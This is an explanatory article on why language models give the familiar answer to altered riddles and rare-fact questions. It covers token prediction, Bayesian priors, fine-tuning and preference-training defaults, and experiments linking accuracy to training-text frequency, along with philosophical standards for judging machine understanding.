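# Why language models fall back on common answers, and how to test whether they understand

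## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what would count as understanding

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it works out which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until it has an answer. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and the strongest solve problems that had defeated specialists. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI settled the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Models also sometimes make the mistake of giving the answer to a well-known question when the one they were asked only resembles it.

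In a popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still explains that Friday is the horse has answered the popular riddle instead of the one it was given. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to introduce an experiment in which nine models treated questions as tricks about half the time after the experimenters had removed the trick. The horse is the common answer here, meaning the one that appears most often in the training text for questions that look like this.

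### From a question to an answer

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give a plain account of the machinery. A model works on tokens, short strings of characters that need not be words: a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers adjusts these lists in the light of the text that came before. The list for "bat" may start with something of the animal and something of the sport in it, and lose the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

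p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program then draws one token according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again.

So a user sees one draw from a spread of possible answers. Suppose a model gives the horse a probability of 0.75 and the calendar 0.25. The log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, is then ln 3, or about 1.1 in favour of the horse. Zero would mean that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative number that the calendar is more likely. A single reply doesn't reveal these probabilities. The calendar has a one in four chance of appearing in any one reply, but if the riddle is asked ten times, as Fascendini and colleagues did with every riddle, there is only about a one in eighteen chance that it never appears. The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. The model divides its scores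 by this number before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one close to 0 makes the model choose the most likely token practically every time.

Part of that spread exists before the details of the question have any effect. A cowboy, a town, a day of the week and a closing "how is this possible?" already make the horse a likely answer, whichever day he leaves. This starting probability is called the prior. Details that point to a different answer sometimes fail to outweigh it.

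The prior comes largely from pre-training, in which the model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example instructions paired with good responses. They also ask people to rate its replies and train it to favour the kind they prefer. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, a setting known as reasoning mode.

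Those steps become part of the input. If the model has just written "Saturday, Sunday, Monday", the literal answer should be much more likely than it was from the question alone. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps record how the model reached its answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning mode works, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it could be removed without loss. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model reasons as a human would. Neither doubts that reasoning mode improves accuracy, so it is worth checking whether it was on when a failure is reported. In the riddle experiment, it was off for all nine models.

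### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An unfamiliar input is one whose content is rare or missing in the model's training text. This covers several situations, and a wrong answer means something different in each.

An ordinary question can ask for a rare fact, such as the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official. If the training text barely mentions the man, reading the question carefully won't help the model, and the best reply is that it doesn't know. If it names the capital city because most officials on record came from there, it is falling back on a common answer.

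An altered problem is a well-known problem that someone has changed so that its well-known answer becomes wrong. The cowboy who leaves on Monday is a mild case, since his horse could still be called Friday. The familiar wording makes the model more likely to give the well-known answer. But the question contains everything the model needs, often in a single word, so a wrong answer can't be excused by missing knowledge.

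The prompt may also set new rules. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the same change to pqrs?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote these for an invented alphabet, with some letters in a different order or with symbols in place of letters, and gave the new alphabet in the prompt. The solver has to learn the new order from the prompt and apply it, which is called context learning. The usual alphabet is still a strong prior, but following it no longer gives the answer.

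In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues draw a related distinction between cases that are merely rare and cases that lie outside the distribution of the training data. It is often hard to tell which kind of case a question presents to a current model, because outsiders don't know what the training text contained. Mitchell makes this point in the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (summer 2026), and adds that she does not know how to talk about transfer to new areas once a model has trained on practically everything in a field.

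For the same reason, a test can look new even though its questions or answers were in the model's training text, which is called contamination. This can happen easily, as with the cowboy puzzle. *BRAINTEASER* (2023), a paper presenting a collection of lateral-thinking puzzles, prints a version in which the cowboy arrives on Friday, stays two days and leaves on Wednesday, along with the solution that his horse is called Wednesday. A model whose training text included that paper has seen both the puzzle and its solution.

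One way to check whether a model has memorized a test item is to give it the start and see whether it can produce the rest. Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40 per cent of the words of each original riddle. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the thirty riddles nearly word for word, which is hard to explain except by recall. Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one. But a model that can't reproduce a riddle's wording may still have learned it in paraphrase. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model has never seen the exact question and pieces the answer together from similar ones. Searching for matching text can't rule this out, which is one reason to test models with altered problems and invented rules.

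### Understanding shown and understanding stated

Demonstrated understanding is the correct use of a concept or rule on cases the model could not have recalled. Asserted understanding is a definition, an explanation or a statement implying that the model understands. For example, a model that explains how to count forward through the week has asserted that it understands the rule, and it demonstrates this by getting the right day in cowboy problems that don't come from any existing riddle.

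In people, a good answer is a fair guide to understanding, though there are exceptions. Mitchell mentions the student who has memorised a textbook problem with its solution and is lost when the teacher changes it slightly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that inferring understanding from good answers is unsafe in general for language models. When a person explains a thing well, we expect them to be able to predict its behaviour and diagnose its faults too, because these abilities tend to come together in people. In a model, they may rest on separate mechanisms of very uneven quality. Mitchell gives the example of a chatbot that writes a coherent little story and then often fails, in weird ways, on questions about it. Other researchers have measured a similar gap between defining a concept and using it.

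A model sometimes has more ability than a test reveals. Mitchell's essay cites Hu and Frank (2024), who studied fairly small language models. The probabilities these models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when asked to judge grammaticality directly. Neither a wrong reply nor a fluent definition is therefore enough to establish whether a model has the relevant knowledge.

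### Three standards for genuine understanding

If a model gets the new cases right, people can still disagree about whether it understands, often while agreeing on all the facts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t² and gets only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in performance may well say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. One who thinks it consists in what a system has inside will pick EQUATION and treat the test score as indirect evidence at best.

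By the first standard, correct use across new cases, understanding something means being able to do the right things with it. Chen and colleagues trace this standard to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, to some forms of behaviourism, and to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a text conversation. Most AI benchmarks rest on something like it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses a similar standard for what it calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, as distinct from the embodied understanding that humans have.

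The standard is stricter than it sounds. LOOK-UP cannot answer for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION can. Tests of behaviour can show whether a system meets the standard if the cases are new and varied enough, but someone still has to judge how widely the result applies. Success with objects in a vacuum may be poor evidence of success with feathers in a breeze. Failures need the same care. Keller and Eisenmann object to researchers who take a failed set of modified puzzles as proof that a model lacks the whole capacity, since capacities come in degrees and vary among humans too. That seems right, but the failure is still real, since a model can have a good grasp of calendars and still make mistakes about them whenever a puzzle mentions a cowboy.

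**The right kind of internal processing.** In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in tables. No real machine could store enough replies, but in any conversation the tables cover, Block's machine would answer as sensibly as a person. Talking to it would therefore not reveal that it was only looking up replies. Anyone who thinks this machine understands nothing must be judging understanding at least partly by how the replies are produced, and not by behaviour alone.

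Queloz and Beckmann reach a similar conclusion from a practical example. A doctor consults a model about a patient because the case is unlike most others. The model scored 95 per cent on a benchmark of diagnoses, but it could have done so by relying heavily on shortcuts. Only something that stays the same from case to case could justify trust in a new one, and that has to be found in how the model produces its answers. Even if a sceptic calls everything the model does pattern-matching, the doctor still needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or just the usual wording of case reports. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is the question of understanding under another name. Mitchell likewise wants models to give the right answer for the right reason. Bubeck, by contrast, finds it more productive to ask what models can do.

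The evidence for this standard comes from research into models' internal workings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects such findings. In 2026, Beckmann and Queloz discuss one of them at length. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which symptom to check for next. They found that the model reached its reply, "visual disturbances", through an internal representation of preeclampsia, a disorder that the prompt never mentioned. When they suppressed that representation, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence about this one inference. A finding about the small model Llama-3.1-8B supports a broader claim. The model uses the same 28 neurons to answer ordinary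 sums and questions such as which month comes eight months after June.

In practice, such work covers only particular prompts and parts of models. A system may also contain a representation that it doesn't use, and we would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, whatever a brain scan showed. The findings also don't suggest that a model's understanding is located in one place. Queloz and Beckmann describe many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some crude, which add to or outweigh one another. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, likewise grants that such systems often achieve understanding, in a form he calls fractured. If this picture is right, a model may compute the calendar answer correctly and still reply with the horse, and its behaviour alone would not distinguish it from a model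 that never computed the calendar answer.

Some philosophers and researchers argue that understanding language requires a connection to the world beyond text. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Searle argued that the person does not understand Chinese, however good the replies look from outside. In 1990, Stevan Harnad developed this idea into the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every word leads only to more words, so some of them have to connect to things the learner can see or do. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models, arguing that a system that learns from linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning, no matter how large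 it becomes.

Some philosophers say that a model can borrow the connection between words and things from the people who wrote its training text. Those people, or others they learned from, had encountered strawberries and Napoleon, so a model's words refer to strawberries and Napoleon through theirs, much as our words refer to people who died before we were born. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also starts from the model's reliance on human text, but concludes that the competence belongs to the human writers and that the model has bypassed the grounding problem without solving it. The term "grounding" may cover too much. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of it, including reference to things, sensory and motor contact, and communication. Many current models also take in images and use tools, so the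 argument from form alone fits them less well than the text-only models it was aimed at.

Test scores help little in applying this standard, and even a complete map of the model's internals might not be enough. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with a different but very similar Alex would have left the system in the same state. If it understands only the Alex it met, the difference lies entirely in its history. Judging a model by this standard would therefore mean examining where its data came from and what contact it has had with the things it talks about, then deciding which kinds of contact count.

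## Theory: why training makes the common answer the default

Suppose a model recognises what kind of question it is being asked, but cannot tell a thousand questions of that kind apart. In the training text, 700 of them have the answer A, 200 have B and 100 have C. Pre-training pushes the model towards matching these frequencies, so that for each question it gives A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%.

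### The best guess without looking

During pre-training, a number called the loss measures how bad each prediction was, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make this number smaller. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.36, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. Since the model can't tell the thousand questions apart, it has to use the same probabilities q for all of them, and its average loss is

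loss = −[0.7 ln q(A) + 0.2 ln q(B) + 0.1 ln q(C)]

This is smallest, at 0.80, when q copies the shares in the training text: 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Spreading the probability evenly gives 1.10. Putting 98 per cent on A and 1 per cent on each of the others gives 1.40, because the correct answer gets only 1 per cent on the 300 questions where A is wrong. The excess over 0.80 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

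A model that can extract nothing from the input does best to predict the overall distribution of answers. If A is right for 70 per cent of the questions, and B and C for the other 30 per cent between them, the model accurately assigns those probabilities. But at a temperature close to 0 it picks A every time, so B and C disappear from the output.

Always picking A also gives the highest score, with 700 questions right. Drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities would get 540 right on average (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54). A developer who compares models by counting correct answers will therefore prefer the one that always picks A.

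### Adding evidence from the question

Most questions contain some evidence about the answer. Bayes's rule gives the right way to combine that evidence with the prior, which is to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a model has to count the letters in a string, and the right answer is 29. The numbers in this example are invented. As an answer to such questions, "30" is ten times as common in the training text as "29", so the prior odds are 10 to 1 for 30. What the model picks up from the string favours 29 by 4 to 1, meaning that it would pick this up four times as often from a string of 29 letters as from one of 30. Then

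odds of 30 against 29 = 10 × 1/4 = 2.5

If these are the only two candidates, 30 has a probability of 71 per cent, and at a low temperature the model outputs 30. If the evidence favours 29 by 100 to 1, the odds fall to 10 × 1/100 = 0.1, and the model outputs 29. The output switches from 30 to 29 when the evidence for 29 exceeds 10 to 1. In log-odds, the prior and the evidence are added instead of multiplied. The prior contributes +2.3, and the evidence contributes −1.4 in the weak case or −4.6 in the strong one.

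Anyone who counts the letters correctly can be certain that there are 29. The 4 to 1 ratio therefore describes how much evidence the network extracts from the string, which can be much less than the string contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, got much stronger evidence from the same question by spelling the word letter by letter, and it found the single D.

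Following Bayes's rule is sensible on average. If the invented odds are right, 30 is the correct count 71 per cent of the time in the weak case, so a model that answered 29 would make more mistakes. Someone who writes an altered problem picks a case where the common answer is wrong, so a prior that helps on ordinary text favours the wrong answer on the test. That isn't a flaw in the prior, but a model that read the deciding word properly would have evidence strong enough to overturn almost any prior.

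Speech recognition engineers combined a prior with evidence in this way long before chatbots existed. They looked for the sentence that maximised the probability of the sentence itself times the probability of the recorded sound given that sentence. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* explains that they used "language model" to mean only the prior, which is the first of these probabilities. A modern language model has no separate part for the evidence, and nobody programmed it to multiply odds. We need experiments to tell whether it behaves as if it multiplies them, but its preference for common numbers when counting, or for probable text when decoding ciphers, fits the idea.

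### Unfamiliar inputs and weak signals

Bayes's rule doesn't explain why an unfamiliar input should provide weak evidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that on inputs unlike the training data, a neural network's predictions often drift towards a single value, whereas many researchers had expected erratic predictions and confident errors. They call this value the optimal constant solution, which is the output that minimises the average loss over the training data if the network has to ignore the input. For the cross-entropy loss, it is the overall distribution of answers, or 70/20/10 in the example above. For a network trained to minimise squared error when predicting a number, it is the average of the training values.

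A layer in such a network multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, then adds a list of constants that are the same for every input. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training inputs, and these patterns use only a few of the directions in which such a list can point. An unfamiliar input produces a list that points partly in other directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. The next layer weakens the signal further, while the constants do not shrink. By the last layers, the constants determine most of the output.

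To check whether the constants alone produce the best blind guess, Kang and colleagues calculated what a trained network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. The output was close to the optimal constant solution. They partly explain this with a proof about a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. Training sets its final constant in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest, the constant reflects the overall mix.

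They traced this mechanism in small image networks, including a four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits and a 20-layer network for tiny photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank. A 50-layer network trained on larger photographs showed the same trend. To test the wider claim about predictions, they trained networks on eight datasets and ran each network on data that differed from its training data.

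| Training data | Difference in the test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10: small photographs | Artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet: photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome: product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17: living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26: objects | New subclasses of the same classes |
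| SkinLesionPixels: images of skin | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace: faces, with ages to predict | Blur |
| Amazon: product reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a separate program to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions generally came to the optimal constant solution. Some of the networks predicted a value together with a margin of error, and their margins grew wider as the inputs became less familiar. This is evidence that the networks weren't just producing smaller outputs because the signal was weak. Smaller outputs would also flatten a classifier's probabilities, but they would have made these margins narrower.

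The exceptions included images of digits altered specifically to fool the network, which made the signals inside it grow and moved its predictions away from the blind guess. Similarly, when the experimenters added impulse noise to the faces, the network estimated higher and higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles. They say they don't know why blur and impulse noise had opposite effects.

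The wrinkles seem to me the more useful case for understanding altered riddles. 

A changed version of the cowboy puzzle is full of familiar cues that point strongly to the horse, unlike a blurred input, whose signal fades as it passes through the layers. Weak signals better explain what happens with questions about obscure facts, where the network recognises very little. The experiments also didn't test anything close to a chatbot. The only text model among them, DistilBERT, sorted reviews into categories and didn't generate text.

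The blind guess also depends on what training rewards. In another experiment with CIFAR10, a network learned to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) or for abstaining (0). Naming a class without seeing the picture earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. As the noise increased, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to name classes, kept naming them.

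### Fine-tuning brings its own default

A chatbot is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, and it could revert to the distribution of answers from either stage. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the small part of the fine-tuning data that is unfamiliar to the pre-trained model determines which. When a fine-tuning question is about something the model already knows, training can build on that knowledge. When it isn't, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to learn what answers to such questions generally look like. The model then gives the same kind of answer to any later question whose answer it doesn't know.

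They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open model, with multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. They treated a question as less familiar if the model gave its correct answer less probability before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model. For the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both copies favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards 25 per cent for each letter, and the second moved towards 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C. The second copy was therefore moving towards the mix of answers in its unfamiliar training questions, rather than the mix in its fine-tuning data as a whole, which also included A and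 D.

The same method can train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, Kang and colleagues (2024) replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on whether it could answer the question.

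They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining cost 3 points under one scheme and nothing under the other. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has one chance in four of being right, so a guess is worth

1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−3) = −1.75

An answer with probability p of being correct scores 5p − 3 on average. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6, but if abstaining scores −3, answering is better whenever it has any chance of being correct. As expected, on unfamiliar questions the models trained with a score of −3 for abstaining guessed, and those trained with a score of 0 abstained.

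This is good evidence that fine-tuning can set the default, since changing the fine-tuning answers for unfamiliar examples changed the model's guesses. But it comes from one small model and narrow tasks. A commercial assistant is fine-tuned on a huge mixture of tasks, where unfamiliar examples may not all lead to the same blind guess.

### Facts that appear only once

Statistics can be used to estimate how often a pre-trained model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a million birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another. Einstein's appears in many texts, but someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only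 been pre-trained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, help estimate how much the model didn't see. The method uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, a large share of birthdays that appear only once suggests that many others never appeared, and the model can only guess those.

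The theorem itself says that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E the number of possible wrong answers, N the number of training examples and δ a measure of poor calibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third can be large. With s at 20 per cent and a million training examples, the guaranteed error rate is below 8 per cent even if δ is zero, and with a hundred million it is about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so there isn't much room to improve the bound for large N.

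Calibration means that the model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of this. Pre-training tends to provide it, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can reduce its loss by rescaling them. Later training can remove it. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. The result therefore doesn't show that a finished assistant has to invent birthdays.

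The theorem also assumes that the correct answer to each question is chosen at random from the possible ones, unrelated to the answers to other questions; that there is only one way to write it; that the training data contain no mistakes; and that the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Relaxing several of these strict assumptions would probably add errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out. But the assumption of randomness limits what the theorem can explain. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), states that there is no statistical reason why pre-training should cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. This limit applies to the cowboy's calendar and the 29 letters, which both follow rules.

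The theorem also doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. If every date is equally likely, there is no common answer to fall back on. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, even though the prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. For birthplaces, a model guessing blindly does have a common answer to fall back on, such as the capital city.

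Kalai and colleagues attribute a model's guessing after fine-tuning to the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.6 gives a penalty of 1.5 points, the same trade-off as in the milder reward scheme for Llama 2, with the numbers halved.

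### Whether preference training rewards typical text

If the people who rate a model's replies tend to like familiar wording, preference training will favour common answers even when others are just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the raters' preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists had already found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe text that is easy to process.

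To look for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and had two pre-trained models calculate each reply's probability. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the replies' log probabilities raised the odds of getting the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 with one model and 1.47 with the other. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so that result isn't evidence about people.

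Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a bias would do. They assume that the reward for a reply is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the model before preference training. Training looks for the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence. The best solution is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

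When several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out and only the exponent matters. With γ = 2, for example, squaring 70, 20 and 10 per cent and rescaling gives about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. A larger exponent brings the leading answer closer to 100 per cent.

The exponent strengthens whichever answer was already ahead, right or wrong. In the letter-counting example with weak evidence, squaring turns odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of 30, the wrong answer, into 6.25 to 1. With strong evidence, odds of 10 to 1 in favour of 29, the correct answer, become 100 to 1. Ratings also depend on quality, so a rater who notices that 29 is correct pushes the model towards it. Typicality bias should therefore have most influence on jokes and stories, where many replies are equally good, and on questions where the rater can't easily check the answer.

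The measured α doesn't show how large γ is in practice, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, whereas their formula uses the probability of the whole reply, which is on a different scale. Typical replies may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who liked them for that reason would produce the same correlation. So the evidence supports a preference for typical text, but doesn't show how much of the narrowing that preference causes.

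In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrate this narrowing with a simple test. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30. The result shows that a temperature of 1 no longer guarantees a visible spread of answers, but it doesn't measure a prior learned from training text, because the prompt supplied the percentages.

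They could repeat such tests after every training stage of the open model OLMo-2. They measured the distance between the requested distribution and the actual answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. It rose from 0.24 after pre-training to 0.32 after training on example replies, then to 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The distance grew before preference training began, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. The Mistral model in their study also did worse than its pre-trained version, and its developers describe fine-tuning it only on example replies.

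In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the composition of the training data also affects how varied a model's replies are. They followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through fine-tuning and measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62 per cent of this variety while learning from example replies, which came from only two other models, and another 4 per cent in preference training. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38 per cent from the examples and 23 per cent in preference training. By the end, the reasoning version retained 34 per cent of the original variety and the other version 38 per cent. Models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent on average.

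Turning off the written reasoning didn't restore the variety, and accuracy fell, so the narrowing must lie in the model's weights. Not all of the lost variety is a real loss, because some of it was mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained model was right in 56 per cent of attempts and the reasoning version in 93 per cent.

Other researchers attribute the problem to the training objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, based on its finding that the penalty strongly biases models towards majority preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to concentrate a model on a few outcomes, even when others are equally valid. These explanations and typicality bias could all be true,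 but nobody has yet shown how much each contributes in a commercial model.

### Which common answer, and how much evidence

In each theory, a model with little to go on falls back on a default, but the theories differ on which one. It could be the most frequent answer in the pre-training text, the usual reply to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions, or whichever answer preference training has strengthened. These can differ within the same model. Some models, for instance, tend to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after pre-training. They started from a known habit and looked for its source, which is easier than predicting a habit from the data.

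Even if pre-training alone sets the default, identifying that default is still difficult because a question can resemble several kinds of question, each with its own common answer. The cowboy puzzle resembles other cowboy riddles, where the common answer is the horse, but it also resembles ordinary questions about days of the week, where the common answer is Monday. Counting answers in the training text doesn't show which one is the default unless we also know which kind of question the model is treating as relevant.

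If the prior and the strength of the evidence are known, Bayes's rule gives the exact point at which the evidence overturns a common answer. Researchers can estimate the prior where the training text is public, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the network extracts from a particular input, and the input's rarity doesn't reliably predict that. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared how well models counted letters, which are common in text, and emojis, which are rarer. GPT-3.5 did better with letters, while GPT-4 did slightly better with emojis. To find out how much evidence it takes to overturn a common answer, researchers have to vary the frequency of the answer and the content of the question and see when the model changes its reply.

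## Accuracy and frequency in the training text

Most things mentioned in a large body of text appear only a few times. In the open training corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), which has 3.6 billion tokens, about 13,000 people, places and other entities have more than a thousand hyperlinks each, while about 3.2 million have between one and ten. Researchers call the rare entities the long tail. If models fall back on common answers when they have little evidence, they should get more questions wrong about rarer entities. Where the training text is public, researchers can check this by counting how often each entity appears.

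### Counting facts and numbers

For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that matched each of a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The measure is rough. When they read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of matching documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered about 25 per cent of the questions with ten matching documents and more than 55 per cent of those with ten thousand.

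Arithmetic shows a similar pattern, which is more surprising because people can solve a sum without having seen it before. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave the open model GPT-J-6B two solved examples, then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. They ranked the first number in each problem by how often it occurs in the training text. The model was 78 percentage points more accurate on problems whose first number was in the most common tenth than on those whose first number was in the rarest tenth. For addition, where it got 88 per cent right overall, the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the training text, so the model had plenty of chances to learn about them.

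### Whether rare items are simply harder

These are correlations, and rare items may be harder for other reasons. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so a schoolchild's accuracy might well follow the same curve. One of the comparisons by Razeghi and colleagues is harder to dismiss. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common but almost the same size. (23 is a prime number, which could matter to some methods of multiplying.)

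In one of two tests of the objection, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered a similar set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the rare questions weren't confusing. But these people had the background text in front of them, so their scores don't show whether the facts are hard to remember.

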